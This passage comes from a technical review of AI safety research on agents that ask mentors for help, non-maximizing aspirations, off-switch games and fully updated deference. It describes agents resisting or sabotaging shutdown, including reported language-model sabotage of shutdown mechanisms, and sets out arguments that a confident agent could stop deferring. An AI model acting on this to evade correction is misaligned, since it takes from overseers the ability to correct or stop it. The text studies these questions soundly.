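Another way to avoid maximising is to give the agent a target range. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that tries to keep several measures within acceptable limits, called an aspiration. In one example, a person wants ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for no more than €1 each. Any result that meets these conditions is acceptable, and the agent gains nothing by finding a cheaper one.

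The agent plans with a model of its environment:

1. It picks a few reference policies whose average results surround at least part of the target range. With one measure, such as rent, it needs two policies, one that earns a lot and one that earns little.
2. Before each action, it gives every action it is considering its own target range, and mixes those actions at random so that the average result stays within the overall range.
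3. After each action, it shifts the range to fit the new situation, shrinking it if necessary so that the agent can still achieve it.

Dima and colleagues prove that the agent achieves its aspiration on average whenever the reference policies make this possible. Many actions usually satisfy the aspiration, so the agent can use other criteria to choose the more cautious ones.

Unlike a quantiliser, this agent needs no record of ordinary behaviour. It may also need to ask fewer questions, since a person can often say what would be good enough without ranking every possible result. The owner of the house might ask for £10,000 to £12,000 in rent and no decline in its state of repair.

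But the guarantee covers only the average. An agent that earned nothing half the time and £22,000 the other half would average £11,000 and meet the owner's target for rent. The proof also relies on the agent's model of its environment being correct, and the guarantee doesn't cover harm that the chosen measures leave out. For example, an agent could meet both of the owner's targets and still let the house to someone who made the neighbours miserable.

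## Designs in which the agent keeps asking

An agent can decide whether to ask in each new situation, instead of deciding once that it has learned enough. It acts on its own if the situation is familiar and asks a mentor if it isn't. A mentor is a trusted person or policy that can choose an action in the agent's place. The agent managing the house could then collect rent and call plumbers by itself for years, and still ask the owner when a developer offers to buy the garden.

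An agent like this might ask too often to be of much use. Several researchers have therefore tried to prove that it can eventually ask only rarely and still be safe.

### Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe

Most theories of learning by trial and error allow any number of mistakes, as long as the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies agents for which a single mistake can be irreparable. In its model, the payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

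A low average loss isn't enough to avoid catastrophe, because small risks add up. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has less than a 0.01% chance of lasting 10,000 steps. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all steps minus the agent's. The aim is for both regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of steps grows.

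The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people find out whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only what the mentor does when asked. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume "local generalization", meaning that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations. L is a constant, and the distance depends on the features that describe each situation.

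Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with this assumption, any agent whose questions become rare is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others.

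Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections never get an answer, so the agent has to guess about 90% of the time, and half of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess has an average 0.0025% chance of causing a catastrophe, so after about 450,000 of them, the agent's chance of having avoided one is about 0.001%.

### When rare questions are enough

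The mentor in that proof follows no pattern that the agent could learn. The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn to predict. Plaut and colleagues give two versions of this condition.

One version limits the class's Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that an adversary who picks the situations can force the best learner to make in predicting the mentor. The other limits its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the policies in the class can produce every combination of answers. For example, the class of rules "call a plumber if the leak is worse than a certain level", with a different level for each rule, has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep choosing leaks ever closer to the cut-off. The VC version also requires the situations to be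 spread out enough that no group of them is more than a fixed number of times as likely as it would be in a uniform draw.

Under either condition, both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero. The algorithm works with a long list of policies that the mentor might be following, each with a weight. At every step, it does the following:

1. With a fixed small probability, it asks the mentor as a check, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
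2. It picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights, and notes the action that this policy recommends.
3. It looks for the most similar situation on record in which the mentor took that same action. If even this one is too different, the agent asks the mentor what to do and adds the answer to its record.
4. Otherwise, it takes the recommended action.

The checks keep the number of mistakes down, and the comparison with past situations limits how much risk each mistake can add. The agent compares its situation only with those in which the mentor took the action it is considering, because a similar situation in which the mentor did something else is no evidence that this action is safe.

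### Environments where mistakes last

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result on avoiding catastrophe to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments where one action can permanently rule out good outcomes. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. An agent that can only experiment has no way to tell which is which before choosing.

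Some definitions of regret hide such mistakes by comparing the agent with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up. By that measure, an agent stuck with low reward has zero regret, since nothing it could do would help. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the total reward that the mentor and the agent each collect when they start from the same point and follow their own paths.

They proved that the agent's total regret and its total number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. Suppose that one feature, ranging from 0 to 1, describes each situation, L is 1, and the Littlestone dimension is 1. Over a million steps, their algorithm makes a random check at 3.2% of them. The agent makes at most about 32 mistakes on average, each adding at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If the mentor is perfectly safe, the total risk is therefore at most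 3.2%. Over 100 million steps, the limits are 100 mistakes and a total risk of 1%.

The risk is lower over the longer period because the agent knows the period's length in advance and becomes stricter about what counts as familiar. Within a single run, the total risk never falls, and the agent is as likely to make a random check on its last step as on its first. If nobody knows how long the agent will work, it can restart the algorithm with a longer planned period each time the previous one ends.

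These figures get much worse as situations become more complex. With n features and T steps, the agent makes random checks at a rate of T^(−1/(2n+2)). For ten features and a million steps, that rate is 53%, and getting it down to 1% would take 10⁴⁴ steps. This is mostly because the agent starts with no data and has to cover a ten-dimensional space with its own questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting it with a set of past examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

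### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get an agent to ask for help by making it believe that large losses are possible. Its actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designer picks. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new.

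Suppose L is 999 and renting out the house reliably earns 0.9 per step. A new scheme would earn either 1 per step for ever or −999 per step for ever. If p is the chance of the bad result, the scheme is worth an average of 1 − 1,000p per step. The agent will therefore keep renting out the house unless p is below one in 10,000.

The agent considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. At each step, it goes through the following rules:

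1. If a mentor is in the middle of an episode, the mentor chooses the action.
2. Otherwise, the agent calculates V, the expected value of its best plan. V is an average of future rewards in which later rewards count for less. If V is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses this action.
3. Whatever the value of V, the agent also has a small chance of starting an episode, in which a randomly chosen mentor acts for a set number of steps.
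4. If no mentor has taken over, the agent follows its own best plan.

With L at 999, the agent hands over control if even its best plan has a 0.2% chance of earning −999 for ever, because that plan's expected reward is 1 − 1,000 × 0.002 = −1.

The episodes in the third rule let the agent learn about good strategies that it would be too cautious to try by itself. At step t, an episode begins with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount on future rewards. The table uses γ = 0.9.

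| Step | Chance that an episode begins | Length of an episode | Share of actions chosen by mentors in episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 12 steps | 56% |
| 1 million | 1% | 23 steps | 19% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 35 steps | 3.3% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 46 steps | 0.5% |

An agent that acted once a minute would take almost two years to reach step one million, and mentors would still be choosing nearly a fifth of its actions at that point. It would begin about 7,000 more episodes over the next million steps.

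Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually does about as well as the best of its mentors, or better, at almost every step. The number of steps at which it falls short by more than any fixed margin grows roughly as T^(2/3). They also proved a limit on how many times the agent hands over control because V is too low. On average, this is at most

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is the weight that the agent's prior gives to the true environment. If the true environment takes 100 bits to describe, w is 2^(−100). With L at 999 and a discount of 0.9, the limit is then about 690,000 steps.

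### Events that only a mentor may cause first

The safety theorem covers any event that a computer program could recognise from the agent's history. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. If

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

where C is a constant that depends on the programming language, the agent's own plans never cause the event until a mentor has caused it. Nobody has to say in advance which events would be disastrous.

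The proof relies on environments that behave normally until the event happens and then give a reward of −L for ever. Until the event happens, no experience can count against them. If the event is simple to describe, so are these environments, and the agent has to take them into account. Hypotheses about events that have never happened make the agent more cautious here, although Cohen, Bengio and colleagues showed that they can also help an agent get around a KL penalty.

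The L needed for this protection doubles with each extra bit in the description of an event. An L of 999 covers only events for which K + C is less than 10, which probably excludes almost anything worth worrying about. For K + C to reach 100, L would have to be more than 10³⁰, and the limit on safety handovers would grow in the same proportion. A larger L also weakens the performance guarantee, because the main term in its bound grows with the square of L. Even with L at 999, the other numbers above and a single mentor, the bound rules nothing out until about 10²⁵ steps. The agent might do well far sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

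The agent also treats good and bad novelties alike. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that barring an agent from simple unprecedented disasters would also bar it from achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. Bolder mentors might help, if someone could verify that they were safe. The agent might also build a successor without the same restraints, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

### An earlier pessimistic agent

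The Golden Handcuffs agent is a simpler version of one that Cohen and Hutter (2020) proposed in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent selects models of the world, from most to least probable, until their combined probability exceeds a level β. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among these models.

In the three-plan example, each hypothesis can stand for one model. With β at 0.85, hypothesis 1 alone is probable enough, so the agent sells the house. With β at 0.95, the agent has to include hypothesis 2, and the cautious plan has the best worst case. But one favourable answer raises the probability of hypothesis 1 to 98.8%, so the agent excludes hypothesis 2 and sells. Like an agent that uses value-at-risk, it ignores how bad the excluded cases are.

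To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior. It then calculates the value the mentor would achieve if both models were correct. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive amount, the agent asks and the mentor acts. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.8, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5 and the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent asks 15% of the time. An agent whose worst-case value is zero always asks.

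Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, while the probability of asking goes to zero. They also proved that, for a suitable set of models and a high enough β, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of unprecedented event. Ebtekar and Cohen proved how quickly the agent catches up and allowed for several mentors. Unlike the earlier safety result, theirs doesn't depend on how complex the environment is.

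### Doing nothing when there is nobody to ask

Some agents have no mentor, or have one who can't answer in time. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) consider an agent that can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar.

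Liaw and Plaut proved that an agent that always tries the policy on its first turn to see what happens can have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. No algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee low regret if every situation is far from familiar, because the agent can't tell whether acting would be good or disastrous without taking the risk.

Their algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar cases and always abstains outside it. It divides the inside into small cells and acts in each one until it has enough evidence that acting there does harm. The agent therefore experiments only where a loss would be limited. The boundary's distance is ln T, where T is the number of steps, or about 14 for a million steps and 21 for a billion. If situations keep coming from the same distribution, regret grows more slowly than T.

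The agent learns nothing by abstaining, whereas a mentor could have told it whether it was right to stay outside an unfamiliar area. The method also needs an option that is always safe. The agent managing the house can safely turn down an unusual tenant but can't safely ignore a burst pipe. Finally, no single loss in this model is irreparable, since a long enough period of good results could always make up for it.

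### Learning what a person's signals mean

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant want the same thing, but only the person knows what it is. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the person's preference can change every round. The person acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. Over time, the assistant learns how to interpret the person's actions, but it never reaches a point where it knows the preference and can stop watching.

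Regret here is the gap between the pair's total reward and that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both partners, but these guarantee only about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best total, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. If the best pair would earn 0.9 per round, the guaranteed average approaches 0.57 as T grows. If the partners agree on a code in advance, the shortfall grows roughly as the square root of T, which is close to the best possible rate.

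They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best possible result, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. The difficulty arises when a person has fewer signals than preferences. An owner with three buttons and 50 possible wishes has to choose which three responses the buttons should produce to satisfy as many wishes as possible. Reliably doing better than 63% on this choice is a well-known intractable problem.

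No algorithm, however slow, can guarantee low regret if preferences can change in response to what the pair has done. Suppose there are three possible preferences and two signals, and the pair earns 1 point only if the assistant identifies the preference correctly. In each round, an adversary who knows the history can pick a preference that the assistant will identify at most half the time. A fixed code, chosen in hindsight to give each of the two most common preferences its own signal, would have succeeded at least two thirds of the time. The regret is therefore at least a sixth of a point per round, however many rounds there are. The algorithms achieve low regret only if the assistant's behaviour does not affect the person's preferences, but it may well do so.

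### The difference between rare questions and a last question

An agent's rate of asking can approach zero even though it never stops asking. For example, an agent that asks at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on will have asked 1,000 questions by step one million, an average of one every 1,000 steps, and a million questions by step one trillion, an average of one every million steps.

The Golden Handcuffs agent's scheduled episodes follow this pattern, but its safety handovers don't. The expected total number of safety handovers is finite, so there is almost certainly a last one, although the theorem doesn't establish when it will happen. Ebtekar and Cohen also note that an agent's confidence in a claim such as "no future reward will ever be negative" can grow more slowly than any computable function. The agent therefore can't use that confidence to choose a date after which it no longer needs a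 mentor.

These theorems show that, if their assumptions hold, an agent can keep learning without constantly interrupting people, because the average burden per decision can become arbitrarily small. The Golden Handcuffs agent also optimises from the start instead of waiting until it has finished learning. But someone has to remain available indefinitely. A stopping rule would let the owner of the house leave the agent to work alone, while an agent that asks once in 10,000 steps still needs an owner who answers the phone and remembers enough about the house to give a sensible reply.

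The theorems also assume that the agent follows its rule for asking. Whether an agent would want to defer if its program didn't require it to is a separate question.

### What the guarantees depend on

Every result that involves a mentor measures the agent against that mentor, so if the mentor is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually, an agent that does the same can have regret close to zero. Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that where no such person exists it may be better not to use an agent at all. The mentor only has to act safely when in control, and does not have to recognise every dangerous plan. Acting safely may still be difficult after the agent has been acting alone, because the mentor has to take over in whatever situation the agent has created.

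The mentor's answers also have to be sound. If the wording of a question misleads the mentor, an agent that copies the answer will learn the mistake, and this will count as a success under the theorems.

The agent also has to recognise when a situation is new. The algorithms in both papers by Plaut and colleagues don't need information about which features matter, but they need an exact measure of how far the present situation is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a good measure would have to treat the two as very different. An agent whose features leave something out, like the one that couldn't tell shrimp from chicken, would mistake some new situations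 for familiar ones and fail to ask when it should.

Finally, some of these designs are hard to compute. No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly, because it would have to consider every possible program. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates their agent, but it is far too slow to use. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks, which also seem to favour simple explanations, could approximate their design, but have not yet tested this.

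The algorithms that compare situations are computable but can still be impractical. With one feature, a million steps and a VC dimension of 3, the 2024 algorithm by Plaut and colleagues may have to keep weights for up to 69 quadrillion policies.

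## Whether uncertainty about human values should ever be closed

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for designing machines as three principles: a robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain about those preferences, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason of its own to let people correct it, and it might lose that reason once it had finished learning.

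### Why an uncertain agent lets people switch it off

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot with a plan whose value to a human, U, it doesn't know. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A rational human who knows U allows the plan only if it does more good than harm. Compared with the better of its other two options, the robot gains

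Δ = min { P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

by waiting. The first term is the gain over switching itself off, and the second is the gain over acting at once.

Suppose the agent managing the house can only sell it (plan X) or be switched off. At first, selling immediately has an expected value of 0. Deferring to an owner who knows what they want is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the owner blocks the sale when it would be a disaster. The gain from deferring shrinks quickly as the agent becomes more certain.

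| Probability of hypothesis 1 | Sell at once | Ask for approval | Gain from deferring | Share of good plans the owner can wrongly block before deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 98.8% | 8.78 | 9.88 | 1.10 | 11% |
| 99.86% | 9.86 | 9.99 | 0.12 | 1.2% |

When the agent is 98.8% confident that a plan is good, acting alone looks better than asking an owner who wrongly blocks more than one good plan in nine, even if that owner never lets a bad plan through. If the owner misjudges one in ten good plans and one in ten bad ones, the agent is exactly indifferent between asking and acting alone at 98.8%, and one more favourable answer would make it prefer not to ask.

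Closing uncertainty about human values is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot can always do better by inferring what an imperfect human wants than by following orders literally. They also find that the robot performs worse if it is wrong about what the human cares about or how rational the human is, and suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience.

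A designer could try to preserve deference by making the agent less certain than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the added uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched a correct Bayesian calculation. The off-switch game therefore gives a good reason to defer, but only while the agent has real doubts that a person can resolve.

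### When the agent is sure and wrong

The result also assumes that the agent's beliefs about human preferences are sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an action that yields 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe alternative always yields 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the agent believe that the −50 is +54. The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever anyone advises. In 5% of all cases, the agent is faulty and the true value is −50, which causes an average loss of 2.5, more than the agent can make up in the other cases. Adding an off switch that the agent is free to ignore doesn't help, because the faulty agent believes it would lose 54 by shutting down.

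The agent managing the house would make the same mistake if it recorded the −90 as +90. Selling would then look good under both hypotheses, so the agent would see nothing to gain from asking for approval. If the owner tried to stop the sale, the agent would treat the attempt as an error.

In Carey's example, forcing the agent to obey a shutdown order raises the expected result to 0.9. But the losses return if the agent can avoid situations where people could press the button. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, separate module that engineers can verify, and not on the whole model of human preferences being right. This is an argument for keeping correction possible, whether or not the agent has stopped asking questions.

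Milli and colleagues proposed a test for such faults that works as a stopping rule. The agent obeys every order for a set period, then acts on its own inferences only if its model predicted those orders accurately. Otherwise it keeps obeying permanently. Carey points out that an agent could pass this test if it gives a good action and a bad one the same label, because it would predict the person's choices perfectly and then perform the bad action every time.

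An agent with no programming error can also be too confident to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a task in which a robot helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the person's next block must go at the side for the first shape, but could go equally well at the side or on top for the second. A robot that assumes the person is simply building will consider a block at the side at most twice as likely if the person wants the first shape as if they want the second. If the robot began more than two-thirds sure of the second shape, neither move can make it think the first is more likely, so it completes the second even when the person wants the first.

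Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot treat moves as deliberate signals. Someone who wanted the second shape would put the block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side rules out the second shape. The method removes all doubt in one step for tasks where each goal has its own distinguishing move. It can't help with a goal the robot has never considered.

### Values that change

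A correct model of someone's preferences can go out of date. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved difficult trade-offs. Simple models became worse over time at predicting the choices of the least stable participants.

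In the study by Keswani and colleagues, some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning, while others' choices varied more or less at random. An agent should follow a considered change of mind but average out the effects of tiredness, and Keswani and colleagues stress that the two can't be distinguished from choices alone. Two weeks of hypothetical choices are also weak evidence of how values change over years.

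Even if preferences change slowly, an agent can rely on what it has learned for only a limited time. Suppose the owner's wishes have a 1% chance each month of switching from one hypothesis to the other. An agent that is 98.8% sure today will be only 95.9% sure in three months if it hears nothing more. Selling the house is then worth 5.9, slightly less than renting it out, and the gain from an informed owner's approval has risen from 1.1 to 3.7. A stopping rule for changing preferences therefore needs an expiry date. The agent can act alone in the meantime, but should ask again before it does anything permanent.

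Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has an AI assistant and the values that suit people's circumstances keep shifting. Each assistant updates its picture of its user's values at rate λ and pulls the user towards that picture with strength α. If circumstances drift steadily, the model implies that people's values lag behind by 1 + α/λ times as much as they would without assistants, so the lag doubles when α and λ are equal. If the assistants stopped learning altogether, the lag would keep growing. The model assumes that assistants pull users in this way, so the size of the effect in real life is uncertain.

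An agent that keeps up with every change in a person's values still has to decide whose wishes count when it makes a lasting decision. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who recommends weighing the values of the person's past, present and expected future selves. Asking more questions could help the agent predict the future self's values, but not choose the weights.

### Values that no answer would settle

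Other critics deny that there is a true utility function to learn. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, agrees with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. An agent in an assistance game must assume that a person has a utility function, and can be unsure only about which one. According to Spizzirri, the danger begins when a description of human values stops changing in response to the process it governs. Periodic retraining only replaces one fixed target with a newer one.

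However, an agent that never stops learning still has to act, and acting means choosing between conflicting values. Spizzirri raises this difficulty for methods that track several objectives at once, but it applies just as much to an agent whose values remain open. The argument is a reason for people to make the hardest trade-offs themselves, but a weaker reason to keep asking them questions indefinitely, since another answer can't supply a common measure that doesn't exist. Spizzirri accepts fixed specifications for limited tools that people monitor, and leaves open whether anyone can build the alternative.

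The owner of the house might be unable to compare the money with keeping a family home. Benavoli and colleagues prove that people who have to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to the agent, because they may choose differently each time. An agent using the Boltzmann model would see the answers split evenly and conclude that the owner finds the two options equally good. If that were true, adding £100 to the sale price should make the owner prefer to sell, but someone who can't compare the options would probably still be torn. Further answers of the same kind would only make the agent surer of its mistake, so it should allow the owner to answer "I can't compare these".

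Values could also be vague, so that some cases would stay borderline even for an agent that knew everything about the world and the person's mind. Some researchers propose that an agent should keep its idea of what people value permanently imprecise and avoid optimising hard for any one version. Critics object that an agent with vast resources could waste most of them on things people might have valued but don't. One reply is that the loss is bearable if each extra unit of resources matters less to people than the last. The proposal gives the agent a reason to limit optimisation but not to keep asking, since no answer could remove the vagueness.

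### The problem of fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that uncertainty about values won't keep a capable agent open to correction. The argument, known as the problem of fully updated deference, runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent's real aim is whatever its rule for learning preferences would conclude from all the evidence it can get.
2. It can collect that evidence while it is running, by watching people and asking them questions.
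3. It expects to achieve the resulting goal better than people would if they switched it off.
4. Its best plan is therefore to avoid being switched off, learn all it can, and then act.
5. It can foresee this from the start, so it has reason to resist correction while it is still unsure.

In the three-plan example, asking an informed owner to approve the sale was worth 9. The agent would get 10 under either hypothesis if it could instead block the off switch, find out by other means which hypothesis is true, and then choose between plans X and Y. This gain depends on the third premise, and would disappear if the owner could switch the agent off and then carry out the right plan just as well.

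In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. They warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts the absence of other sources as a third condition for deference, besides well-calibrated uncertainty and a human whose decisions are a good enough guide to the robot's objective.

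If doubt remains after the agent has collected all the evidence, the agent averages over the remaining possibilities, which is equivalent to having a single fixed utility function. If the probability of hypothesis 1 were stuck at 90%, for example, the agent would rent out the house indefinitely, because renting has the highest average value. Permanent doubt can keep an agent cautious, but it gives it no reason to consult anyone.

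An agent that resisted correction would do little harm if its learning rule led to the right preferences. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an agent whose rule led to the wrong ones. The agent is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips, but doesn't know which colour they prefer. When its makers try to shut it down, it asks for their favourite colour and carries on.

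In an exchange with Yudkowsky included in the post, Russell objects that this agent gives zero probability to what people really want, which a sensible prior would never do. He argues that if the agent's final goal were slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9% of the best possible result, they would probably be far better off than without it. He adds that continuing to run and observe is itself an action, so the agent has a reason to ask permission unless the action is certain to be harmless, in which case there is nothing to worry about.

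Yudkowsky replies that any learning rule people can currently state would end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an agent that needed no correction, but this doesn't mean people could correct the agent if the rule contained a mistake. The post concludes that the disagreement is over whether the agent could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

Russell's figure of 99.9% refers to the outcome, not to how closely the two utility functions resemble each other. This condition is hard for a strong optimiser to meet, because a proxy that omits one attribute can improve outcomes at first and later do unlimited damage, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed.

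### Whether a well-informed agent should still defer

Some defenders of the uncertainty approach think the argument combines two separate problems. Suppose the agent gives some probability to the true utility function. If it concludes that shutting it down would be bad for people, it may be right, in which case pressing the shutdown button would be a mistake. If it is wrong, a more capable agent should be less likely to make that error. On this view, the real dangers are a bad prior and commercial pressure to build systems that are better at acting than at forming accurate beliefs.

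Critics largely accept this diagnosis but find it less comforting. Many of them wanted agents to accept correction because they didn't expect anyone to write a prior that leads to the right preferences, partly since behaviour alone can't identify those preferences. If deference works only with such a prior, it doesn't protect people when the prior is wrong. Deference could still be useful for a limited period if the science of human judgement kept pace with AI. An agent might also learn the much narrower fact that people want to be able to correct it, long before it had a full account of their values.

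If a prior could lead an agent to the right preferences, developers could let the agent learn them and inspect the result before allowing it to act. Defenders of uncertainty agree that developers should do this, but would still leave the agent with some doubt, because its learning is unlikely to be complete.

Others argue that an agent should stop deferring to people once it knows better. A rational agent can't be expected to follow people who keep changing their minds for no reason. People with good reasons could still influence it, because if they did something the agent had given a one-in-a-billion chance, it should suspect that it had overlooked a hypothesis. This works only if the agent can invent new hypotheses and takes an unexpected order as evidence against its own model, whereas Carey's faulty agent would attribute the order to human error.

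A developer also has to allow for faults that the agent can't detect. Suppose the owner wrongly blocks two good plans in nine. When the agent is 98.8% confident that the owner wants to sell the house, it calculates that selling without approval is worth 1.1 more than deferring. But if its model is broken and the owner wants to keep the house, selling loses 90, which the owner's veto would have prevented. A developer who puts the chance of this at more than 1.2% should keep the veto, even though the agent calculates that removing it is better. An agent can therefore be confident enough to stop asking questions long before its confidence justifies removing the off switch.

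### The price of asking for approval

Suppose the house loses 0.5 in value each week the agent waits for an answer. At the outset, an informed owner's decision is worth waiting 18 weeks for. At 98.8% it is worth waiting about two weeks, and at 99.86% less than two days. Permanent caution also loses value. At 98.8%, an agent that can only rent out the house gives up an average of 2.78, the difference in value between plan X and the cautious plan.

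Approval is also worth much less if the person is inattentive. If the owner approved every good plan but also about 95% of the bad ones, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, deferring at the start would be worth 0.45 instead of 9.

These drawbacks apply mainly to agents that must wait for permission. An owner who can stop the agent at any time, but rarely does, hardly slows it down. But the owner must notice a bad plan early enough to stop it, so the agent could take reversible actions freely and ask for approval only before irreversible ones, such as selling the owner's house.

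### Deference that doesn't depend on doubt

Several researchers have tried to design agents that would accept correction even if they were certain of what people want. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five goals in order of priority:

1. Wait for human approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task well.

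The agent maximises a weighted sum of its scores on these goals, with weights chosen so that sacrificing safety for the task never raises the total. Suppose the task score runs from −90 to 90 and has a weight of 1. In the simplest case, weights of 410, 220, 210 and 200 on the other four goals meet Nayebi's conditions. The agent scores +1 for deference if it waits and −1 if it acts alone, which at a weight of 410 is a difference of 820 points. Honesty, reversibility and the task together can offset at most 800 of those points. The comparison doesn't depend on the probability of hypothesis 1, so the agent would ask before selling the house even if it were completely sure.

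Nayebi proves this for a single decision, and shows that small errors in learning the five scores cause only a small chance of failure. The theorem for longer tasks is much weaker. It requires each safety margin to be more than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount on future rewards. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects can't exceed the weight on that goal, and the sum of the weights is more than 4.5 times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 0.1, which means each step counts for less than a tenth as much as the one before. When γ is this small, the theorem's upper bound on the chance of failure grows more than tenfold with each extra step.

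Nayebi also proves that accepting correction doesn't make an agent beneficial. An agent that always waits for approval can still do harm, because people approve bad plans. To guarantee a net benefit, the overseer must switch the agent off whenever its plan looks worse than shutdown, and shutdown itself must do no harm on average. Anthropic's testers fell well short of the standard this sets for an overseer.

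Benavoli and colleagues would give a shutdown order priority over any amount of success at the task. They cite a 2025 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over a user's messages, so stating a priority in words is evidently not enough to make a model follow it.

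*The Veto Variable* discusses Paul Christiano's proposal to train deference directly, by rewarding it and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. The hope is that further training would then tend to strengthen the deference. However, the agent may look for a form of resistance that nobody thought to penalise.

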